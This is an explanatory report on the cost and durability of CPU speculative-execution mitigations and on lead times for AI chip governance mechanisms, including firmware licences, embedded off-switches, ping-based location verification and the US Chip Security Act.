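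Some new research doesn't defeat the existing defences. In *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution*, AMD responds to a technique that combines several small leaks, mostly of the Variant 1 kind, and concludes that the existing guidance still works. In April, AMD (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a new form of a flaw from 2021. A vendor has an obvious interest in such conclusions, but they are plausible for Variant 1 because a new way to exploit unprotected code doesn't expose protected code.

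### What the fixes cost on newer chips

*Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022) examined whether newer chips with silicon fixes were almost as slow as patched old ones, as they might have been if the fixes had merely moved the same work from software into circuits. It compared five Intel processors, with designs dating from 2014 to 2021, and three AMD processors from 2017 to 2020. Behrens's thesis gives the details.

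The chips differed in speed, number of cores and much else, so the researchers compared each machine only with itself. They ran Linux with its usual mitigations, then turned the mitigations off one by one. Individual runs varied by a couple of percent, about as much as some of the effects they were measuring, so they repeated each test until the margin of error was small.

| Type of work | Slowdown from the usual mitigations |
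|---|---|
| Operations that call the kernel constantly | From over 30% on older Intel chips to under 3% on the newest |
| Scripts in the Firefox browser | 15–25%, with no clear improvement on newer chips |
| Ordinary work inside a virtual machine, from the host's mitigations | Within 3% either way, too small to separate from noise |
| Long calculations in a single program | Usually within 0.5% either way |

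The tenfold improvement in the first row came mainly from mitigations that newer chips could omit. Ice Lake doesn't need to switch between memory maps (KPTI) or clear buffers to protect against the data-sampling flaws. KPTI alone slowed that test by about 10%. On the older chips, each memory-map switch took about 200 clock cycles, compared with under 50 for the instruction that enters the kernel, and clearing the buffers took about 500 more.

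Mitigations for Variant 2 continued to slow every chip slightly, although some of their controls became much faster. An IBPB command took 5,573 ticks on Intel's Broadwell, where microcode supplied it, and 836 on an Ice Lake server. On AMD's chips, the time fell from 7,370 ticks to 808 over three generations. Enhanced IBRS added at most one tick to an indirect branch on the chips that had it, while a retpoline added 21 to 50 ticks on the same chips.

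Browsers gained nothing from newer silicon, which did not fix the flaws that affect them, chiefly Variants 1 and 4. Firefox has to rely on extra instructions. Those that keep a script from reading past the end of a list slow the browser by about 4% on most machines, and similar checks on object types slow it by about 6%. When Behrens forced on the Variant 4 control for a program that normally runs without it, the slowdown reached 34% and was generally worse on newer chips. Intel had reserved the SSB_NO status bit for processors immune to Variant 4, but in early 2022, more than three years after the flaw became public, Behrens knew of no processor that set it.

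In the thesis, dated January 2022, Behrens was cautiously optimistic. All the flaws that still slowed new chips dated from 2018, and those found in the next three years had either been fixed quickly in hardware or could be mitigated with little slowdown. Retbleed followed about six months later. Its patches mostly slowed older chips, but Downfall affected Ice Lake, one of the newest designs in the study, and Intel warned that its microcode fix could slow some workloads by up to 50%. The fix for Branch Privilege Injection slowed the Alder Lake chip its discoverers tested by up to 2.7%. These figures come from different tests and can't simply be added to Behrens's, but they show that the slowdown from fixes on the newest chip at launch doesn't reliably predict the slowdown three years later.

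### Mitigations that people turn off

Since 2019, Linux has had a single start-up setting that turns off most of these mitigations. Someone who runs only their own trusted programs on a machine has good reason to use it, because none of those programs is designed to steal secrets from the others.

Software distributors also make this choice for their users. In 2025 Canonical, the company that publishes Ubuntu, decided to drop the Spectre mitigations from its version of Intel's Compute Runtime, the software that lets programs do calculations on Intel graphics chips. The change was planned for Ubuntu 25.10, and Wccftech's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance* puts the performance gain at up to 20%. Intel agreed to the change and had already left the mitigations out of its own published builds.

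Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, quotes the companies' reasoning that the kernel already mitigates Spectre, so a second layer in the graphics software no longer justified the lost performance. Schneier, a well-known security writer, agreed with the trade-off. The change was smaller than his title suggests. It applied only to calculations on the graphics chip and left the kernel's mitigations on, according to the Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance*.

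Linux developers have made similar decisions for far more people. Full protection against the data-sampling flaws requires turning off hyperthreading, which runs two streams of instructions on one core. Linux leaves it on by default even on vulnerable chips, because its developers considered the risk acceptable given the loss of speed. Most programs also run without the control for Variant 4. Linux applied that control automatically to Firefox and similar programs until a release in January 2022 changed the default.

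In all these cases, people gave up a mitigation that protected them or their users because they valued speed more. A usage limit on an AI chip would not protect the chip's owner, who would have even less reason to leave it on.

### Flaws in the update channel

Microcode updates repaired many of the flaws in the table, but the update system has also had flaws. In early 2025, Google researchers disclosed a weakness in how several generations of AMD processors checked the signature on an update. The weakness let someone with full control of a machine load microcode that AMD had not approved.

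For most owners this was a modest danger, since an intruder with full control of a machine can already do nearly anything to it. The danger is greater when the owner is the person under suspicion, because a governance feature delivered by microcode would depend on this same check to stop the owner from replacing the feature.

*SKYFALL*, a 2026 attack on AMD processors, also starts from privileged control of the machine. It exploits gaps in AMD's earlier mitigations for a related group of flaws. Researchers used it to read data from "confidential" virtual machines, which are supposed to be private even from the company that owns the server, and to recover decrypted microcode updates. Access to the decrypted updates weakens the protection that Brickell said encryption gives users who have not yet installed a fix.

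The hardware root of trust has had flaws too. In a promotional report, Intel (2026) claims that AMD reported seven times as many vulnerabilities in its root-of-trust firmware as Intel did from 2023 to 2025. That ratio implies that Intel had some as well. The comparison deserves some suspicion, because Intel was counting a rival's faults and a vendor that looks harder for faults will report more of them.

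### Whether the silicon fixes lasted

On a favourable reading of this history, the silicon fixes worked, because they removed the flaws they targeted and made computers faster again. A less favourable reading is that they dealt with particular cases while the underlying problem carried over from one generation of chips to the next.

In *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, Randal (2023) says that flaws like Meltdown have proved manageable, while flaws like Spectre have been "far more resistant to countermeasures". Randal also criticizes the industry for still using slow older mitigations that protect little when better ones exist, and expects generations of processors to get slower as fixes accumulate and still be vulnerable.

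The record supports Randal's division fairly well. None of the later attacks in the table brought the original Meltdown back on a chip with the silicon fix, and operating systems can still leave KPTI off on those chips. Meltdown was a mistake with a clear correction, but Variant 2 comes from branch prediction itself. Designers want the predictor to learn from recently run code, and they have to anticipate every route by which one program's history could affect how another runs. They have missed at least one such route in every generation of Intel's enhanced IBRS chips from Cascade Lake to Alder Lake, and in AMD's designs from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

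The data-sampling flaws fit this account less well. Intel fixed the 2019 group in silicon, but Downfall was later found in a neighbouring part of the same chips. Randal's forecast about speed also looks too pessimistic for programs that call the kernel often, at least on the evidence up to 2022, though it describes browsers well.

Moghimi reports that the industry widely agrees on the lasting fix, which is to isolate hardware resources thoroughly, for example by never letting two customers share a core at the same time. Even then, the processor has to clear everything inside the core before the next customer uses it, and today's chips do this slowly because their designers never expected to need it. Until that changes, vendors will keep relying on software and microcode, which they can change quickly. One or the other supplied the main repair for every flaw in the table, including those in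 chips that already had silicon fixes.

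## 2024 to 2026: how long chip governance features are expected to take

Published lead times for chip governance features range from three months to nearly eight years. All are forecasts, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still lists lead time among the open research questions. The range is wide partly because some features need only new firmware while others need new circuits, and partly because researchers measure lead time between different start and end points.

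*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gave the shortest estimates, for licences enforced by a chip's firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gave the longest, for functions built into the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart) covered firmware, new chips and an option in between. CNAS estimated how long leading firms would need to harden their chips against tampering.

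| Layer | Estimate | What it counts | Attacker assumed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Petrie: 3 months for a prototype, 6 for a sturdier version, 12 at best to deploy | Start of work to release for new and existing chips | Owners who cannot tamper with thousands of chips | Own judgement, plus an analogy with an earlier Nvidia feature |
| Firmware | Scher and Thiergart: 1–3 years | Start of design to use | A state with physical access | Quick expert judgement |
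| Added processor and enclosure | Scher and Thiergart: 1–3 years | Start of design to fitting on existing chips or servers | A state with physical access | Quick expert judgement |
| New silicon | Scher and Thiergart: 2–5 years | Start of design until new chips are a large share of computing power | A state with physical access | Quick expert judgement |
| New silicon | CNAS: 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more | Start of work to a hardened design, then to wide deployment | Varies from mostly cooperative owners to openly hostile ones | Expert judgement |
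| New silicon | Petrie and Aarne: 3.7–7.9 years | Start of work until older chips drop out of the most advanced AI training | A well-funded attacker with physical access | Judgement for the design, data for the replacement of old chips |

### Licences enforced by firmware

Petrie's 2024 proposal is a detailed design for the expiring licences that CNAS had suggested, using security hardware that some AI chips already have. Each licence is a small file that states which chip it is for, how many ticks of the chip's clock it allows, and its own serial number. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> ticks, which is about six days of use at two billion ticks a second. The chip then works as follows:

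1. At start-up, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. It also refuses any version older than a minimum recorded in secure memory.
2. The firmware looks for a licence. It checks the regulator's signature, the chip's identity and the allowance, and makes sure the serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
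4. If it finds one, it records the serial number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The design therefore needs a chip that verifies its firmware, blocks a return to old versions and has memory the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100, a widely used AI chip, has all three. The documentation does not give the amount of free secure memory, and Petrie guessed that only tens or hundreds of bits might be unused.

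That could limit how quickly a regulator can act. The safest way to record a used licence is to blow one of the chip's microscopic fuses, which nobody can restore. A chip with 100 spare fuses could use one licence every 18 days for five years. A regulator who wanted to stop the chip would have to wait for the current licence to run out, along with any others the owner had saved up. To prevent hoarding, Petrie proposes that before issuing more licences, the regulator demand an attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

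Petrie based the three- and six-month estimates on the simplicity of these steps. The only precedent Petrie offered was the limit Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which was probably harder to build because the chip had to distinguish mining from other work. Petrie also warned that an accurate estimate would require chip design details that manufacturers keep private.

The estimate assumes that the manufacturer wants to do the work. Outsiders cannot do it, because the chip accepts only firmware the manufacturer has signed. In April 2026, two years after Petrie's proposal, Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed hardware-enforced licences as needing research and development.

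New chips could leave the factory with the licensing firmware installed. Owners of existing chips would have to install it themselves, then raise the minimum version so that the old firmware no longer worked. Petrie suggested requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of approval for future purchases. These measures would have little effect on smugglers, who could leave the old firmware in place.

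Mistakes would also be hard to reverse. If a signed version had a security hole, any owner who had not updated past that version could keep exploiting the hole. Petrie therefore wanted independent researchers to attack the design before release, but an emergency leaves little time for such testing.

An owner with the right equipment can also attack the chip physically. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common method, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the power supply at the exact moment when the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip has no protection against this, the check can wrongly succeed. Petrie thought the attack would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty is a reasonable defence against most companies, but Scher and Thiergart assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars. They think firmware licences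 are very unlikely to stop such an attacker on their own, though security cameras around the chips might make them effective.

### Adding a processor beside the chip

A separate security processor would avoid both the weaknesses of existing chips and the wait for new ones. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes one, called a "guarantee processor", that sits between the AI chip and everything else so it can inspect all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure around the two chips, the system erases the secret keys needed to sign attestations, and it can also destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses.

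Scher and Thiergart expect adding an extra processor to be faster than redesigning AI chips because the processor can be much simpler and slower than the chip it guards. Manufacturers could produce it in large numbers without competing for the most advanced factories or waiting for the next generation of AI chips.

The lower end of the paper's estimate of one to three years looks optimistic. For one use of the device, the paper allows one to two years for development and about another year to mass-produce it and fit it to existing chips, or two to three years in total. Elsewhere, the paper gives two to five years for the full design. It reports low confidence in most of its estimates, which assume worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

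Scher and Thiergart thought there were a few million high-performance AI chips in the world in late 2024, and fitting a device to each would require locating it and getting temporary access to it. In a treaty between rivals, each side would also need to be confident that the other had not hidden a back door in the processor or the enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne looked for places to put such a device in existing servers. It could plug into a spare expansion slot or replace the network card that carries data between AI chips. Replacing the card is attractive because a company other than the chip maker might be able to do it. However, an owner can disconnect an added part more easily than one inside the chip.

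They were interested in added parts because they wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They chose that deadline because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030 and might still be using that hardware well into the 2030s. Writing in April 2025, they estimated that even the fastest programme to build the functions into chips would not displace older chips from advanced training until about the end of 2028.

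### New silicon

CNAS thought that commercial chips already had many of the functions chip governance requires. Its estimate of 18 months to four years is mainly for making those functions resistant to tampering. It proposed doing this in stages, starting with chips on which tampering leaves permanent marks. Inspectors could check those chips from time to time, and later generations would resist tampering well enough to need fewer inspections.

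Ansari reports that the CNAS researchers expected wide deployment to take another four years. If the two stages run one after the other, the total is five and a half to eight years.

That is close to the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range. These estimates come from informed people, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the estimates probably share the same assumptions. Aarne co-wrote both reports, and Scher and Thiergart thanked Petrie for comments or discussion.

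Petrie and Aarne's figure is also the sum of two periods:

| Part | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the function to all the leading chip designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Older chips dropping out of the most advanced AI training | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Total | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |

The design time is a rough guess, because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules and Petrie and Aarne found only some sources saying that a major change takes three years from design to release.

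The figures for older chips match an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Epoch measured how long chip designs stay in "frontier" use, from a chip's release to the publication of the last AI model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time by training computation. It excluded designs that developers might still be using, which left 12. Their median frontier life was 2.7 years, and the median for the five newest was 3.9 years.

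The figures of 2.7 and 3.9 years are medians for two overlapping groups of chips, and individual lifetimes vary more widely. Epoch considers the newer group more relevant because it dates from the start of industrial-scale AI training. Lifetimes in that group ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Putting those figures into Petrie and Aarne's sum gives 3.3 to 8.5 years.

Petrie and Aarne also start counting later than Epoch does. Epoch counts from a chip's release, whereas Petrie and Aarne count the same number of years from the release of its replacement, when the older chip is already partway through its frontier life. In Epoch AI's data on installed Nvidia chips, the Ampere and Hopper generations first appear almost three years apart. At that pace, a chip with a frontier life of 3.9 years would have little more than a year left when its successor arrived. Adding one year instead of 2.7 to 3.9 lowers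 the total to roughly two to five years, the same as Scher and Thiergart's estimate for new chips.

Scher and Thiergart think new chips need over a year to become a large share of the total, citing Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy. The installed-chip data support this. The previous generation fell below half of Nvidia's total computing power within five quarters of Ampere's first appearance, and Ampere fell below half within four quarters of Hopper's.

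This happened quickly because the total was growing fast. If every new chip has a governance feature from some date, no old chips retire, and total computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, the share of computing power without the feature after *t* years is 1/*g<sup>t</sup>*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, the share without the feature would be 40% after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the share would still be 30% after three years.

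Old chips can remain in use even as their share of computing power falls. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's installed pre-Hopper chips had slightly more total computing power than all its installed chips had two years earlier, so their owners could still train anything they could have trained in 2022. Displacement is therefore a useful measure if a government wants to control whoever is training the largest models. It is much less useful for a fixed limit on dangerous training, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips each year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise expects a significant fraction of the world's computing power to remain outside any hardware-based system during a long transition.

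To avoid a long wait in an emergency, CNAS recommended building the security features into the most powerful AI chips in advance and leaving them unused until they were needed. A government could then respond by switching on or updating features already in place.

### An off-switch that has to be in the circuits

Some designs have to be built into the silicon. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI chip. Each would control a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as some of its addition or data routing, and would stop that work unless the block had recently received permission.

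When the chip turns on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates a long random number, which the owner passes to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that number alone, so an old licence can't be reused. The block checks the signature, tops up its allowance and counts down as it works. The switch turns the chip off by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no internet connection.

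Firmware could follow the same steps, but only in one place, where a single well-timed power disturbance might defeat it. With the blocks, an attacker has to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the calculations they control. Petrie placed the security transistors right beside the working ones to make this harder. Nobody can add this protection to a finished chip, because it comes from how the circuits are laid out and wired together.

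Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Petrie's main goal was to resist a secret billion-dollar project by a non-government group to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a government was a more ambitious goal.

Building the protection into the circuits also makes some mistakes permanent. In the main design, the manufacturer wires in the public key that the blocks use to check licences, so no update can replace it. If someone stole the matching secret key, they could indefinitely license every chip that has that public key. If the authoriser lost every copy of the secret key, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie recommended keeping backups, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to issue a licence.

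Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors will be enough once the blocks include the extra circuits that smartcards and payment terminals need. Those circuits stop attackers from learning secrets by measuring power use or from disturbing the power supply. Petrie gave no lead time for the design but suggested that it could go into the next generation of AI chips. The estimates for new silicon would apply to it, and the longer ones seem more realistic because Ansari lists such switches among the features that still need research.

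### What is ready, and what software can do

Ansari based the feasibility ratings for the 20 mechanisms on a review of published work, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records; electricity monitoring; inspections of data centres; export controls |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Location checks by signal delay; chip registries; attestation using the security features of current chips |
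| Needs research and development | On-chip metering; off-switches in the circuits; licences enforced by hardware; the guarantee processor and its enclosure |
| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties; built-in limits on how fast chips exchange data |

None of the mechanisms in the top row requires changing a chip. Location checking has moved up since April, at least for cooperative owners, because Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to run its software.

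This gives sceptics of hardware mechanisms a good argument. If a government mainly wants to know who is using large numbers of AI chips, the companies that rent them out already have most of that information. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues rated two measures as "highly feasible": using those records, and having cloud companies refuse service to customers who break the rules. In another paper, Heim and co-authors called enforcing rules remotely through hardware "highly speculative" and "unproven".

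Software can also produce stronger evidence than ordinary records. Petrie and Aarne describe programs that run on the general-purpose processors managing the AI chips and record how a developer trained a model. A sealed-off area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, attests that nobody has altered the programs. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on this in 2025. This approach is the easiest for outsiders to build, but it depends on the processors' existing security hardware.

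These methods are much weaker when the suspect owns the machines, because an owner can replace ordinary software or keep the chips out of any cloud company's records.

Scher and Thiergart argue that letting inspectors in can often substitute for hardware technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in under a year if governments allowed it. They could also limit the network connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run AI models but could not easily join a large training run. In an emergency, a country could unplug its chips, and others could verify this by checking the electricity supply, although any useful work the chips were doing would also stop.

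The network limits may not last. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Milton Mueller, the strongest sceptic in Ansari's review, argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general. If Mueller is right, the problem affects software, inspections and new silicon alike. It affects the slowest mechanisms most, because training methods have more time to change before those mechanisms are ready.

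## 2025 to December 2026: the Chip Security Act and its deadlines

In May 2025, members of the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require checks that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another forbidden country. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The first version gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification, slightly less than the 216 days chip makers had between Google's report of Spectre and Meltdown and the public announcement.

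The bill is a response to smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips went after the first export.

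### How 180 days became a year

A marked-up draft of the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, extended the deadline from 180 days to one year. It also listed several acceptable methods and required chips to be "secured by" a security mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one. The new wording allowed methods that don't change the chip, such as an inspector's visit.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version with the one-year deadline in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

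| | May 2025 bill | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| What would satisfy it | Location verification | Inspections, company attestations, location checks or another approved method | The same |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years, then yearly for 3 years |
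| Stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate, within 2 years of the study | Optional for Commerce, within 2 years of the study | The same |
| Latest date for the first stronger mechanisms | 3 years | 4 years | 4 years |

A company attestation is a written confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, unlike the signed statement that a chip produces. It must come from a US-based company, one of its subsidiaries or another body that Commerce considers reliable. Commerce would decide which method applied and could vary the rules by region and company.

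Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft rules, and a year to finish them. A chip company that waited for the draft might have only 95 days to comply. But Commerce could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, which makes the one-year deadline less harsh because companies would be adopting something that already works.

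Anything that needs more development falls under the slower schedule for stronger mechanisms, such as protection against tampering. The four years in the table apply to the first study. Commerce could wait until the seventh year to require a mechanism that it identified only in the last yearly study, five years after enactment. It might also require nothing, because "shall" in the original text has become "may".

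Lawmakers weakened the bill in other ways. The original version would have required Commerce to study ways to verify what work a chip was doing, and to alter how chips function once smugglers have them. The 2026 list omits both, though they come closest to the metering and expiring licences that researchers have proposed. Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

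In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Rehman has no legal training but points out that the deadlines are upper limits, so Commerce could act sooner. Rehman also points out that the inspections are merely "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment out beforehand. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by making some visits at short notice.

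The bill would also miss many chips already abroad. Its main requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a foreign data centre that stayed there would seem to fall outside that requirement, although Commerce could still check and record its location.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Of the methods in the bill, ping-based location verification is the one that would add a function to the chip. It relies on "landmark" servers, whose positions the checker knows and trusts. A check has four steps:

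1. A landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have travelled in that time.

If *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2. Suppose an exporter has a licence to sell a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server across the strait in Singapore receives the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 1,200 kilometres in that time, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

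The real chip in Johor might be only 30 kilometres from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables don't run straight, and the chip needs time to produce the signature. These delays make a chip look further away than it is. They can cause false alarms about honest owners, but they can't make a chip in Shenzhen look like it's in Malaysia. The server can reduce false alarms by repeating the test and using the shortest time.

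If a smuggler left an ordinary computer in Johor to answer the pings, it wouldn't have the chip's key, so it would have to forward each random number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. The delay would show that the chip was not in Johor. The computer couldn't reuse old replies, because each ping contains a new random number. The scheme depends on the key staying inside the chip. If the smuggler extracted it, as researchers extracted the attestation key from an Intel processor in the Foreshadow attack, the computer in Johor could sign the replies itself.

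Transformer reports that GPS, an alternative to timing, relies on signals that are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found that timing is much less precise than GPS, but harder to fake and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### Why existing chips might be enough

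A secret key in the hardware would be the slowest part of such a system to add, but some chips already have one. Nvidia's H100 can prove its identity cryptographically, which cloud companies use to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a machine. Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the key needed for location checks is already in its processors. Developers have also demonstrated ping-based checks on H100 chips.

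The remaining work is mostly software, servers and administration. Someone has to write code that answers pings promptly, install it on the chips, and keep a register of where each chip is supposed to be. According to Transformer, IAPS research suggests that rolling out the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. IAPS also estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The H100 demonstration used servers rented from Google, so the checker may not need to build many of its own.

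These sums are small compared with the value of the smuggling they are meant to curb. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, puts the value of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion. Even if the IAPS figures were ten times too low, money would not be the main obstacle.

### Six months or three years

Some critics called the original 180-day deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. That estimate is reasonable for new silicon, and some published estimates for governance features built into chips are longer. But a ping-based check doesn't need new silicon if the chip already has a key, and the 2026 text does not let Commerce require hardware changes for location checks. The objection would be stronger if Commerce wanted keys that could survive an attack by a well-equipped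 laboratory.

Transformer reported IAPS's estimate that companies could put location checks into practice in as little as six months, but added that the time for a systematic rollout was unclear. Even that best case almost exactly equals the original deadline in the May 2025 bill, which would have left Commerce no time to write the rules first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS report co-authored by Avellar, says governments could implement the methods it covers in about a year, which fits the revised deadline better.

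The chip industry doubted that anyone could set a sensible deadline yet. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. They wanted proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale", and pointed out that many data centres are "air-gapped", with no outside network connection, so they can't respond to a ping. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

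The Center for AI Safety replied that the industry was opposing deployment and then citing the lack of it as evidence against the technology. This is a fair criticism of demanding worldwide proof in advance. The trade groups were right about air-gapped data centres, but the bill lets the owners of these centres use inspections or attestations. Huizenga's amendment gives the industry part of the review it requested, during the 210 days before Commerce reports to Congress.

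Nvidia belongs to the Semiconductor Industry Association, but in November 2026 Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that they could implement the bill's measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

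As a cosponsor of the bill, Foster has an interest in reporting this, but the account is believable. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop". The industry association's statement doesn't flatly contradict Foster's account, because the association represents many companies, and some of their chips may lack the functions Nvidia's have. Still, "potentially infeasible" poorly describes a feature that the leading maker of AI chips apparently thought it could provide.

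### Nvidia's software and the kill-switch argument

By the time of Foster's interview, Nvidia had been offering relevant software for almost a year. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free, open-source tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, lists its three advertised uses as mapping a customer's chips worldwide, monitoring their health and verifying their integrity cryptographically.

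Nvidia announced its requirement for overseas neoclouds 18 days after the interview. It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there. It gave no start date for the software requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The tool already runs on more than 100,000 chips, which weakens the claim that location checks are untested. It is weaker evidence that the checks would catch smugglers, because customers use the tool to verify their own chips and have good reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. A shell company that plans to disappear after delivery has no such incentive. Nvidia would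 not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Nvidia had opposed control over its chips much more strongly in August 2025, after the Chinese authorities questioned whether they were secure. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden means of access, and a kill switch lets an outsider turn the chip off. Nvidia argued that either would give hackers a way in. It also risked losing sales, because foreign customers who suspected that American chips were being used to spy on them might buy from Chinese rivals such as Huawei.

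The security argument is strong against a secret way to disable a chip, but a ping check does not need one. The software can be open to inspection and need not read the customer's data, and the chip keeps working if it fails the check. Nvidia has accepted part of this distinction. The Center for AI Safety quotes it as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The drafters had ruled out a kill-switch requirement in July 2025, about three weeks before Nvidia's statement.

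User control makes enforcement harder, however, because an owner who controls the software can switch it off. A check would then show only that the chip had stopped replying, which could mean smuggling, a broken network or a machine in storage. To address this, Huizenga's text allows a rule requiring companies to report failed checks to BIS after a reasonable time to repair the mechanism.

### What location checks can find

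The most thorough assessment comes from Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They examined five kinds of method: in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner in October 2026 that only in-person inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security.

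The CSET researchers then compared the cost-effectiveness of pings and inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. A result that consistent probably doesn't depend on a single favorable assumption, but it does depend on the range of assumptions the researchers chose. It also shows only which method finds diverted chips at lower cost. Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations" and that inspections remain useful for following up suspicious results.

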